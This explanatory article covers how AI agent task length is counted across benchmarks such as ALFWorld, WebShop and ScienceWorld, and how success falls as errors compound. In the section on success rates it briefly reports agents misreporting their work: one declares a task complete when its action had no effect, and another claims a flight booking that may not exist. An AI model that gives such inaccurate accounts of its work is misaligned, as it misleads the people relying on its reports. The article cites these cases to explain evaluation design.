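# How agent success falls as tasks get longer, and how task length should be measured

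## What a task horizon is and how agents are scored

An AI agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly reading a description of its surroundings, choosing an action, and reading what the action changed. Researchers test agents in simulated homes, web shops and science laboratories, and on ordinary software. The horizon of a task is its length, most often the number of actions needed to complete it. Agents usually succeed less often as the horizon grows, and how steeply their success falls affects how much work people can leave to them unattended. To measure this fall, researchers need rules for counting actions and for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, but neither rule is standard. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that the field defines horizon inconsistently, which makes findings hard to compare.

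### One task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets tasks similar to "put a heated potato on the table" in simulated homes where an agent can read and act entirely in text. The agent starts with the goal and a list of the room's furniture, such as a fridge, a microwave, a dining table, cabinets and drawers, but the list doesn't show where the potato is. If the agent sends the command "go to fridge 1", the simulator carries it out and returns a sentence reporting that the fridge is closed. The agent uses that sentence, the goal and the record so far to choose its next command, and the cycle repeats.

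Suppose the potato is in the fridge and this simulator heats food only if someone has opened the microwave first. An agent that tries the fridge straight away can finish in eight actions.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the fridge | The fridge is closed |
| 2 | Open the fridge | A potato and some eggs are inside |
| 3 | Take the potato | The agent holds the potato |
| 4 | Go to the microwave | The microwave is closed |
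| 5 | Open the microwave | It is empty |
| 6 | Heat the potato | The potato is hot |
| 7 | Go to the table | A plate and a mug are on it |
| 8 | Put the potato on the table | The goal is reached |

The assumption about the door adds a step, because ALFWorld's heat command works with the door shut. Under ALFWorld's rules, the task in the table needs seven actions. *StateFlow* (2024) includes this shortcut in its instructions to the agent. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) gives an example in which an agent with a potato at a closed microwave can look around, go to the bin, open the microwave or heat the potato directly.

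A *step* is one action the agent sends to the environment, in whatever unit the environment accepts. In ALFWorld, crossing the kitchen is a single step, though a robot would need many small movements to do it. A command that achieves nothing also counts as a step, even though ALFWorld only returns "Nothing happens".

A single call to the model can cover several steps. Most agents produce one action per call, but in *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) train agents to send several actions at once. The simulator executes them in order until the batch ends or an action is invalid. An agent that sent steps 4 to 6 together would use three steps and one call.

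In the notation of Yang and colleagues, *g* is the goal, *o*ₜ the observation after *t* actions and *a*ₜ the action the agent takes next. The agent's history at that point is

*h*ₜ = (*g*, *o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

and its policy, the rule by which it acts, assigns a probability to each possible action given *h*ₜ. The environment meanwhile has a full state, most of which the agent cannot see. The potato is in the fridge from the beginning, but it enters the history only at step 2.

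A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. It lasts from the first observation until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a cut-off. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for this, and work that descends from reinforcement learning uses "episode".

### Required length and realized length

The eight actions in the table form a *reference solution*, a known correct way to do the task. Reference solutions come from planning software, human demonstrations or programs that researchers write by hand. The number of steps in a reference solution is the task's *required length*. Ideally, the solution is the shortest possible. Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy completes it. They count eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. In *The Horizon Gap*,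 Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) likewise treat horizon as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which agent attempts it. They also distinguish horizon from the amount of text a model can take in at once, since an agent that keeps short notes can complete a long task with a small context window.

*Realized length* is the number of steps an agent actually took in a run. Suppose a second agent in the same kitchen opens ten cabinets before it tries the fridge, which takes 20 steps at two per cabinet. It also uses 6 steps on failed attempts to put the potato down before it has walked to the table, and another 6 on three needless trips back to the microwave and out again. With the eight steps the task requires, the total is 40. Both agents put a hot potato on the table, and the required length is 8 for both, but the second agent's run is five times as long as the first's.

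Published logs show the same thing on a smaller scale. *RELACE* (2026) includes an ALFWorld run in which the agent has to cool a potato and put it on the dining table. It goes to the table first, finds a potato there, and finishes in six steps with no detour. In a log from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng et al., 2025), the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop, and takes ten steps when six would have been enough. In three of the four extra steps it looks in the wrong places, and in the other it opens a microwave it didn't need to open.

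Those three steps were hardly mistakes, because the agent had no way to know where the eggs were and the fridge was a sensible guess. Reference solutions often come from a solver that has information the agent lacks. ALFWorld takes its tasks from ALFRED, a visual benchmark whose demonstrations are produced by a planner. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *ALFRED* that this planner knows the position of every object, so it never has to search, and that its solutions are not guaranteed to be the shortest.

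Suppose the potato is equally likely to be in any of five closed places, and each wrong guess adds two steps, one to walk there and one to open the door. A faultless agent that never checks a place twice will make two wrong guesses on average, so a task whose required length is 8 will take it 12 steps on average and 16 at worst. Realized length therefore includes the steps the task requires, the steps added by not knowing the room, and the steps added by the agent's errors, and the total alone isn't enough to tell how many came from each.

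This is why required length is the better description of a task. Wang, Bai and colleagues would say that an agent that spends 50 actions repeatedly failing at one part of a simple job is failing at a short task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a task of twenty operations that repeated failures stretch to eighty. A researcher who sorted runs by steps taken would classify the potato task as short for the first agent and long for the second. If the long runs failed more often, the reason might simply be that struggling agents take more steps.

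Required length also has a weakness, because someone has to supply the reference solution. This is easy for the potato task, but an open-ended job such as repairing a large program may have many correct solutions of very different lengths. The required length then depends on which solution the evaluator recorded.

The *step limit* is the number of steps after which the evaluator ends a run and counts it as failed. Evaluators set different limits. Feng and colleagues allow 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online store. *AgentSpec* (2026) allows 200 on a set of seven ALFRED tasks, whereas the original ALFRED evaluation stops a run after 1,000 steps or once more than ten actions have failed. The agent that needed 40 steps for the potato task succeeds with a limit of 50 but fails with a limit of 30, even though its first 30 steps are the same in both cases.

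### Success rate and progress score

The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the agent reached the whole goal. If the goal is to put a hot potato on the table and the agent does so in six runs out of ten, its success rate is 60%. A run that ends with a cold potato on the table, or with the hot potato still in the agent's hand, counts as a failure.

Agents are scored on the state of the environment because their own accounts may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) shows a similar failure by an agent told to cool a potato and put it in the microwave. Its command to put the potato in had no effect, but it closed the door and declared the task complete.

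A model's choices vary between runs, so a single run per task gives a noisy measurement, and evaluators often repeat each task. Even with ten runs, the standard error at a true success rate of 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, so an observed difference between 60% and 50% could easily be chance. This uncertainty is worst for long tasks if a benchmark contains only a few of them.

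Some benchmarks also take speed into account. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed such a score for agents that have to find their way to a place, and ALFRED adapts it to household tasks. Write *S* for success (1 or 0), *L*\* for the length of the reference solution and *L* for the realized length. The score for a run is

*S* × *L*\* / max(*L*\*, *L*).

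The agent with the 8-step run scores 1, and the agent with the 40-step run scores 8/40, or 0.2. The formula rewards efficiency, but its average is no longer a success rate. An average of 0.5 may mean that half the runs were perfect and half failed, or that every run succeeded in twice as many steps as necessary.

A *progress score* gives partial credit for the portion of the goal that the agent reached. This is useful because success rates treat a run that failed at the last moment the same as one that never got started, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentBoard*. ALFRED computes its progress score from conditions on the final state. For "put a hot potato slice on the counter" there are four: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and leaves a cold slice on the counter has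 met two of the four, so it scores 50% for progress and 0 for success.

Ma and colleagues score an agent's progress against a list of subgoals. To clean an egg and put it in the microwave, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink and put it in the microwave, and each subgoal is worth a quarter of the score. The score at any step is the highest share of subgoals the agent has matched at any point so far. ALFRED's score depends only on the end of the run, so the two methods can differ on the same run. An agent that puts a potato on the table, picks it up again and then runs out of steps would keep its credit for the placement under the first rule and lose it under the second.

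The larger difficulty is that progress scores can rise as tasks get longer even when success rates don't. An agent that misses exactly one subgoal in every run has a progress score of 1 − 1/*K* on tasks with *K* subgoals, which is 50% for two subgoals, 80% for five, and 95% for twenty. A graph of progress against length would show this agent getting better on longer tasks, although its success rate is zero at every length.

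Ranking agents by progress can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose two agents each attempt a task with ten subgoals ten times. The first reaches eight subgoals every time but never completes the task, so it scores 80% on progress and has a 0% success rate. The second completes the task in five runs and stalls after two subgoals in the other five, which gives it 60% progress and a 50% success rate. The first agent has the higher progress score, but the second is more useful to someone who needs the task completed. Progress scores help show where agents tend to get stuck, particularly when every agent's success rate is close to zero, but they are a poor substitute for success rates in claims about how long a task an agent can complete.

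### How fast success falls, and in what unit

The two questions to settle are how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer and what unit to measure task length in.

How quickly an agent's success falls as tasks get longer depends on how length is measured. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that need 8 commands and on 60% of tasks that need 24. Its success rate falls by a little under 2 percentage points per extra command. If each command stands for five small movements, the same results show a fall of less than 0.4 points per movement. Converting at a fixed rate like this changes only the scale of the curve. But some commands stand for more movements than others, and if the longer tasks also involve more walking, the shape of the curve changes too.

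A run that is long in one unit can also be short in another. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get the location of some code from a colleague. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting for a reply from someone the agent had never asked. The agent's only effects on its surroundings were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The run was therefore long when measured in actions but very short when measured by its effects. Other possible units are the number of calls to the model, the amount of text it processes, and the time a skilled person would need for the same job.

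The evidence comes from mathematical models of how errors accumulate, benchmarks that sort tasks by length, robot tests that chain several instructions, experiments that lengthen or shorten a single task, records of past runs, comparisons between environments, and timings of people at work.

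## How benchmarks count the steps a task needs

The average task takes about 50 steps in ALFRED, 49 in ScienceWorld, 12 in VirtualHome and 11 in WebShop. These counts are hard to compare because a step can be a different amount of work in each benchmark. A step in ALFRED may be only a turn to the left, whereas a step in ScienceWorld can take the agent into another room. The counts were also collected differently, since ALFRED's comes from a planner that knew where everything was and WebShop's comes from people who had to look around.

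### Household tasks in ALFRED and ALFWorld

An ALFRED agent sees a simulated home through a camera and chooses among 13 actions. Five move the agent forward a short way, turn it left or right, or tilt the camera up or down. Seven let it pick up, put down, open, close, switch on, switch off or slice an object, which it must also mark in the camera image. The last action ends the run.

To build ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues described each room to planning software in a formal language, added a goal such as a heated potato on a table top, and recorded the actions the software found. They did this for 2,685 combinations of task, object, destination and room, with three random arrangements of the agent and objects for each, which produced 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 actions. The same request in the same kitchen therefore has three reference solutions, and their lengths can differ just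 because the potato started further from the microwave in one arrangement than in another.

ALFWorld adds larger commands to the same simulator. Shridhar and colleagues explain that "go to", "heat", "cool" and "clean" each stand for several of ALFRED's actions. When an agent uses "go to" to reach a fridge in the visual simulator, a controller finds the shortest route and sends the individual moves and turns.

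Researchers can also count subgoals, which are parts of a demonstration such as walking to an object, picking it up or heating it. ALFRED tasks have 7.5 subgoals on average.

The table below counts the steps in the heated-potato task in all three units, for an agent that knows the potato is in the fridge. The lengths of the three walks are assumptions, but the other ALFRED actions follow from what an agent can do in the simulator. To heat the potato, the agent has to open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door, switch the microwave on and off, open the door again and take the potato out.

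| Part of the task | Subgoals | ALFWorld commands | ALFRED actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fridge | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Open the fridge and take the potato | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Walk to the microwave | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Heat the potato | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Walk to the table | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Put the potato down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 44 |

The number of ALFRED actions per ALFWorld command varies. One command stands for twelve actions when the agent walks to the table, seven when it heats the potato and one when it puts the potato down. If the table were ten moves further away, the task would need 54 actions in ALFRED instead of 44, but still only 7 commands in ALFWorld. Sorting tasks by ALFRED actions therefore partly sorts them by room size. Sorting by ALFWorld commands removes the effect of distance and gives more weight to closed doors and the number of objects involved.

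ALFRED's average of 50 actions doesn't apply to ALFWorld's tasks either, even after conversion, because ALFWorld leaves out some of ALFRED's task types. It excludes slicing tasks, which require the agent to find a knife first, and tasks that involve carrying things in a movable container.

The unit also determines which mistakes an agent can make. An ALFRED agent can bump into the counter on its way to the fridge, which can't happen to an agent that types "go to fridge 1". Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on text commands and tested it in rooms of a kind it had seen in training. It completed 40% of tasks when the whole environment was text. The same design completed 19% in the visual simulator, where an object detector supplied its descriptions and a controller carried out its commands. With perfect detection and movement, the figure rose to 37%. The commands were of the same kind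 throughout, so most of the difference came from detection and movement, which the command count leaves out.

A step count gives every action the same weight, but some steps in ALFRED are much harder than others. Shridhar and colleagues tested an early model on one subgoal at a time, after replaying the planner's demonstration up to that point. In familiar rooms, the model scored 85% for heating, 51% for walking to an object and 32% for picking one up, on a measure that also penalises detours. Heating takes more actions than picking something up, but microwaves look much the same in every kitchen, so the model could almost memorise the sequence.

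### Written programs in VirtualHome

VirtualHome is a set of simulated homes in which characters carry out written programs. Each line of a program is one step, naming an action and the objects involved. One program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on the sofa, and watch the television. A walk across the room counts as a single step, as in ALFWorld.

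In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) collected these programs from online workers. Some workers described household activities in ordinary language, and workers then translated the descriptions into programs by stacking blocks in an interface adapted from Scratch, a coding tool for children. Workers were asked to include every step a robot would need, even those people leave out when they talk to each other. The resulting 2,821 programs averaged 11.6 steps.

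Workers often wrote different programs for the same activity. The collection has 128 programs for watching television and 69 for making coffee, and Puig and colleagues measured how many steps two programs for the same activity shared in the same order. Two television programs shared 3.65 steps on average, or 40% of the longer one. Two coffee programs shared 4.56 steps, or 26%. The longer program in a typical pair therefore had roughly nine steps for television and seventeen for coffee, so the five-step television program above is fairly short. A worker who has the character fetch the remote control first will write a longer one.

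*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on tasks from VirtualHome and from BEHAVIOR, another benchmark of simulated housework. Its reference sequences average 8.76 steps for VirtualHome and 14.6 for BEHAVIOR. The earlier VirtualHome average of 11.6 describes a different set of programs, so the lower figure doesn't mean that anyone found shorter solutions to the same tasks. An average length for VirtualHome therefore needs to be reported with the set it describes.

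Li and colleagues also point out that the two benchmarks define goals differently. A BEHAVIOR goal is a state of the house, such as a fridge without stains, and any sequence of actions that produces that state is a solution. A VirtualHome goal can also require certain actions in a certain order. This affects the step count because some actions don't change the state of the house. Watching television, the fifth step of the program above, is one of them, so a purely state-based goal might not require it, and the task would be one step shorter.

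### Searches and clicks in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A step is a search or a click on a text button, which may open a product, select a size, go back to the search page or buy. Reading a page does not count as a step, however long the page is.

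The shortest purchase takes three steps: search, open a product, and buy it. Each option the shopper must select, such as size or colour, adds a step. The shades need two options, so five steps are enough if the first search leads to the right product.

The person who bought the shades took eight steps. They first searched for white shades "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height", opened a product, went back and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades". The second search led to the right shades, and the shopper chose two options and bought them. The first three steps were unnecessary in hindsight, but the shopper could only learn by trying that the store's product pages abbreviate "inches" and "width". In another run, a person took 17 steps to buy a hand-painted pillow cover because they compared several products before returning to the first one they had opened.

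Yao and colleagues trained 13 workers to shop in WebShop and treated the best seven as experts. The experts' runs passed through 11.3 pages on average, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 114. Nearly every step leads to a page, so this is close to the number of steps the experts took. That may be more than the tasks needed, and the average appears to include runs that ended with a product that didn't fully match the request.

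Correct solutions can also be far longer than any of these runs. To measure how much agents lose by choosing badly, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that has access to the hidden scoring rule and tries every option of every product in the search results. When it uses the request itself as the search query, it finds a fully matching product 85.4% of the time, but takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Nobody would base a required length on that program, but its purchases are as correct as those of a shopper who needs five steps.

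### Rival lengths in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. It has ten locations (including a kitchen, a greenhouse and a foundry), more than 200 types of object, and 25 types of action, such as pouring one thing into another or using a thermometer on a substance. One task is to boil a substance, and another is to find out whether an unknown object conducts electricity. The benchmark includes a hand-written solver that searches for solutions with as few actions as possible.

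Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SWIFTSAGE*, list the average length of the solver's path for each of 30 types of ScienceWorld task. The averages run from 7.0 to 132.1 actions, with a mean of 49.26. The mean describes a typical task poorly, because no type averages between 40 and 65 actions. Eighteen types average 40 or fewer, including 15 that average fewer than 30, and the other 12 average 65 or more.

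To decide how many subgoals an agent should plan for, Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, measured a task's length as the longest chain of actions that has to happen in a fixed order. They found these chains in the environment's own solutions for 24 types of task. To boil water, for example, an agent has to fill a pot before heating it, but it can fetch the thermometer before or after filling the pot, so fetching the thermometer doesn't lengthen the chain. The chains have between 2 and 8 actions, with a mean of 3.79 over the 211 test tasks and a median of 4.

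The two measures disagree about which tasks are long, as a few types of task show.

| Type of task | Solver's path (average actions) | Longest fixed-order chain |
|---|---|---|
| Find the longest-lived animal | 7.0 | 2 |
| Mix chemicals | 33.6 | 8 |
| Grow a plant | 69.5 | 3 |
| Melt a substance | 78.6 | 5 |
| Boil a substance | 107.7 | 4 |

Mixing chemicals has the longest chain of any type of task, but the solver needs only about a third as many actions for it as for boiling. Presumably much of the path for boiling is walking, fetching and checking, which take many actions but can happen in more than one order. The solver's path is the more useful measure if every action carries some risk of a mistake, while the chain is more useful if agents mostly fail because they skip a prerequisite.

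The chain lengths are less convincing because they rank a longer task as shorter. Jung and Jung report a chain of 4 for mixing a secondary colour of paint, such as orange, but only 2 for a tertiary colour. The agent normally has to mix a secondary colour before it can make a tertiary one, and the solver's path is longer for the tertiary colour, at 23.0 actions against 15.1. The method counts only distinct actions, so it may have left out a second round of mixing. The measure needs checking before anyone uses it to sort tasks.

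Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) give a third figure for ScienceWorld, 36 steps, in *State-Centric Decision Process*. They write that the solver's sequences "reach 36 steps", as if this were the maximum. It can't be, because Lin and colleagues report averages above 130, and Jeong and colleagues themselves elsewhere give a range of 5 to more than 50. The number most likely comes from a single example, since they also give 36 as the length of the solver's path for "boil water". That is short even for boiling, which takes 107.7 steps on average. The example may be an easy version of the task, since the starting positions of the agent and the objects vary between versions.

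In the same example, a language model planned the boiling task as 7 conditions to bring about one after another, such as having a metal pot in hand. Boiling therefore takes 108 steps if one counts the solver's average path, 36 if one counts its path in this example, 7 if one counts the conditions in the model's plan, and 4 if one counts the actions with a fixed order. The 7 is the least stable because it depends on how finely the model divides the task. Jeong and colleagues allowed one action to satisfy several conditions at once, which happened 37% of the time in ScienceWorld. A planned condition can therefore be a smaller unit than an action, although in the example seven conditions covered 36 actions.

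### Calls, turns, clicks and tokens

Benchmarks that test agents on software use several more units. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and music players, the agent writes short pieces of code. A single piece can call the apps many times, so a task can involve far more calls than turns. In tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It can call the company's systems or message a simulated customer, and the conversation takes longer when the customer gives details one at a time. In OSWorld, the agent operates a complete desktop computer with the mouse and keyboard.

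The same task can therefore take very different numbers of steps. An agent might change a flight with one tool call in an environment like tau-bench, while an agent using a desktop would have to open the airline's site, find the booking, pick a date from a calendar and confirm, using several clicks for each.

For very long tasks, researchers sometimes report tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, places agents in three environments with hidden rules that they must work out by experiment. Runs average more than 35,000 tokens and more than 60 tool calls in the standard version, and more than 200,000 tokens and more than 400 calls in the heaviest. Both versions use very roughly 500 to 600 tokens per call, so the heaviest version is longer by a similar factor in either unit. The two measures would diverge for an agent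 that reasons at length before every call, because it would use many more tokens to run the same experiments.

### Planners, demonstrations, programs and agents' own runs

The counts come from four kinds of source: planners or solvers, human demonstrations, written programs, and the runs of the agents under test.

| Environment | What one step is | Source of the count | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
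| ALFRED | A short move, a turn or one handling of an object | Planner | Mean 50 |
| ALFWorld | A text command such as "go to fridge 1" | The worked example above | 7 for the heated potato |
| VirtualHome | One line of a program | Programs by online workers | Mean 11.6 in 2018; 8.76 for the later set |
| BEHAVIOR | One symbolic action, such as soaking a rag | Reference sequences used by Li and colleagues | Mean 14.6 |
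| WebShop | A search or a click | Runs by expert shoppers | Mean 11.3 pages, range 4 to 114 |
| ScienceWorld | A text command | Hand-written solver | Mean 49.26 over types of task, range 7.0 to 132.1 |
| UltraHorizon | A tool call | Runs by the agents under test | Means above 60 (standard) and above 400 (heaviest) |

Planners tend to make tasks look shorter than they are for an agent that has to search. A small test by Shridhar and colleagues suggests that the step counts from ALFRED's planner are realistic for someone who knows the way. Five participants attempted 100 tasks with the same actions as the models and succeeded in 91%. Accounting for the length of their runs lowered the score to 85.8%. An average successful run therefore kept about 94% of its credit, which corresponds to a run about 6% longer than the planner's. But ALFRED's tasks come with step-by-step directions that other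 people wrote while watching the planner's solution, so the test doesn't show how many steps a person would need without directions.

A solver can also overstate the number of steps a task needs. Lin and colleagues found that their agent reached scores close to the ScienceWorld solver's in fewer steps, especially on the longest tasks. Their agent had a command that took it directly to any room, which may account for much of the difference. If so, the solver's path is longer than necessary for any agent with the same command.

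**Human demonstrations** include the steps people take to search, which makes them a fairer guide to what an uninformed agent needs. They also include hesitation, comparison and wrong turns, so they are usually longer than the shortest solution. How much longer depends on who gave the demonstration. Yao and colleagues remark that shopping in WebShop takes patience and consistency, which some workers lacked. The range of 4 to 114 pages probably reflects differences between shoppers as well as between requests.

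Written programs tend to be too short, because people forget steps that seem obvious. Puig and colleagues drew 100 of their programs and asked five workers to judge whether each was complete. The workers rated 64% as complete, 28% as lacking minor steps and 8% as lacking crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. These omissions probably have little effect on the average. If every incomplete program lacked two steps, the true mean would be about 12.3 steps instead of 11.6. They matter more for individual tasks, because a program that lacks a crucial step doesn't complete the task, so its length isn't the task's length.

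**Agents' own runs** are the least reliable source, because the count changes with the agent. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human shoppers, then trained it further by rewarding good purchases. The extra training cut its average run from 9.4 pages to 4.8, while its success rate stayed at about 29%. Measured by this model's runs, the tasks became about half as long, but only the model had changed. It had become quicker to buy. When asked for the shades and the pillow cover, it searched once, opened one product and bought it, and both purchases were wrong.

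Counting the steps agents take makes a task look short if the agent is careless and long if it persists while failing. UltraHorizon's figures have the same weakness, but a better count would be hard to obtain. The agent must discover rules it doesn't know, and the shortest series of experiments that would reveal them depends on what it guesses first. The average of 400 calls measures how long the tested agents kept working, and an agent with better guesses might need far fewer.

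## What the mathematics of compounding errors predicts

An agent with a small chance of error at every step is less likely to complete a long task than a short one, because it has more opportunities to go wrong. Its *per-step reliability*, *p*, is the chance that it gets a step right when all its earlier steps were right. Suppose that *p* is the same for every step of every task, that steps succeed independently, and that a single error ruins the run. The agent then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p* and completes a task that requires *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ.

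To find the length at which the success rate falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and take logarithms, which gives

*H*ₛ = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula under the same assumptions. The table applies it to three agents, with lengths rounded to the nearest step.

| Per-step reliability | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps | Success at 100 steps | 80% length | 50% length |
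|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 223 | 693 |

Small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon greatly when *p* is already close to 1. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.96 increases the 50% length from 14 steps to 17, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the length from 34 to 69. For *p* near 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), and halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha and colleagues point out that a steady doubling of the horizon therefore needs smaller and smaller gains in *p*. To go from 14 steps to 28 and then to 56, an agent has to raise *p* from 0.952 to 0.976 and then to 0.988. Progress would seem to be slowing on a test of single steps, even though the 50% length doubled each time.

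Toby Ord draws two rules of thumb from the same mathematics in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 70% becomes 49%. The task length an agent can manage 99% of the time is about a seventieth of the length it can manage 50% of the time. For example, an agent with a *p* = 0.99 chance of success at each step completes half of its 69-step tasks but reaches 99% only on single-step tasks.

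The formula also needs a fixed unit, because reliability that is constant per action varies per command when commands take different numbers of actions. If an agent has a reliability of 0.99 per ALFRED action, it completes the 44-action version of the heated-potato task 64% of the time. Its reliability over the seven ALFWorld commands for the same task averages about 0.94 per command, but ranges from 0.99 for putting the potato down (one action) to 0.89 for walking to the table (twelve actions).

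### Errors that the agent repairs

An agent that picks up an egg by mistake can put it back and take the potato. Suppose the agent notices and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm. A step now ends well if the agent gets it right at once or gets it wrong and repairs it, so the effective reliability is

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The agent still makes an error about once every 20 steps, but its 50% length rises from 14 steps to 69.

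Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "correct" a step that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) includes this effect in the formula. If checking spoils a share *d* of the correct steps, the effective reliability becomes *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.01, checking lengthens the 50% length from 14 steps to 35 for an agent with *p* = 0.95, but shortens it from 69 to 58 for an agent with *p* = 0.99, because the more reliable agent makes fewer errors to catch and has more correct steps to spoil.

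A value of 0.8 for *c* looks optimistic. Dastidar, whose company sells the agent, measured one of the agent's checks on spreadsheet tasks. The check caught about 20% of faulty results and the agent repaired about three quarters of those, which makes *c* about 0.15. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted 12 models from points just after an agent had made a real error. The best model completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. Neither study measured exactly *c*, because Dastidar counted whole tasks, and Dokme and colleagues also required the agent to finish the job and, in some settings, to tell the user about the error. If *c* were 0.15 or 0.16, a 14-step horizon would lengthen only to about 16 steps.

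Some errors can't be repaired, as Dokme and colleagues proved for 15 of their 129 starting points. Other errors don't prevent success. In the simulated phone apps of AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. A value of *p* calculated from success rates will therefore be higher than the share of steps the agent gets right.

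An agent may also repair an error several steps later, provided the damage is not yet permanent. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run as clean, contaminated or failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the figure is about 60%. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Recovery is five times as likely as permanent failure at each step, so the agent repairs five errors in six. The success rate per step is then 0.97 + 0.03 × 5/6 = 0.995, which gives 61% over 100 steps.

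### Reliability that changes during a run

The *hazard rate* at a given step is the chance that the agent fails there, given that it hasn't failed before. Where per-step reliability is 0.99, the hazard is 1%. If *h*₁ is the hazard at step 1, *h*₂ the hazard at step 2 and so on, the chance of completing a task is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × (1 − *h*₃) × …

with one factor for each step. When every hazard is the same, this is *p*ᴴ again. The next table compares a constant hazard with one that rises after step 50 and one that falls.

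| Hazard | Steps 1 to 50 | After step 50 | Success at 10 steps | At 50 | At 100 | At 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5% | 1.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Falling | 1.5% | 0.5% | 86% | 47% | 37% | 22% |

All three agents complete 37% of 100-step tasks. A researcher who tested them only at that length and assumed a constant hazard would predict that each completes 13% of 200-step tasks, but the true figures range from 8% to 22%.

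The hazard might rise as the record of past actions grows, because the agent has more trouble finding what matters in it. It might instead fall if the hard part comes early, since an agent that has found the potato it was looking for has only routine work left.

Falling accuracy over a run is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it seems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean per-step accuracy on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and concludes that the hazard rises. But the hazard is the chance of a first error among runs that haven't yet failed, and an average over all runs also includes steps taken after an error. If agents rarely recover from errors, as the same study found, accuracy will fall over a run even when the hazard is constant. Sinha and colleagues showed experimentally that some models make more errors when they can see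 their earlier ones. This makes recovery less likely, but it can't raise the chance of a first error, because the model has no earlier errors to see at that point.

Hazards late in a run are also hard to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can estimate the hazard at a given step only from the runs that survived to it. With *p* = 0.95, about 8 runs out of 100 survive the first 50 steps, and a researcher would have to use those 8 or so to tell whether the hazard at step 51 is 5% or 10%.

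### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with *p* = 0.99, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.80. At 10 steps, the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones, for an average of 51%. At 50 steps, it completes 61% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 30%. The average *p* is 0.895, which would predict 33% at 10 steps and 0.4% at 50. If the mix is the same at every length, using the average *p* always underestimates success on multi-step tasks, because the easy tasks supply nearly all the successes on long tasks and the average understates the agent's reliability on them.

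Someone who pooled these tasks and computed the hazard at each step would see it fall.

| Step | Easy tasks not yet failed | Hard tasks not yet failed | Easy tasks' share of surviving runs | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 33% | 74% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 90% | 11% | 89% | 3.0% |
| 21 | 82% | 1% | 99% | 1.3% |
| 51 | 61% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 1.0% |

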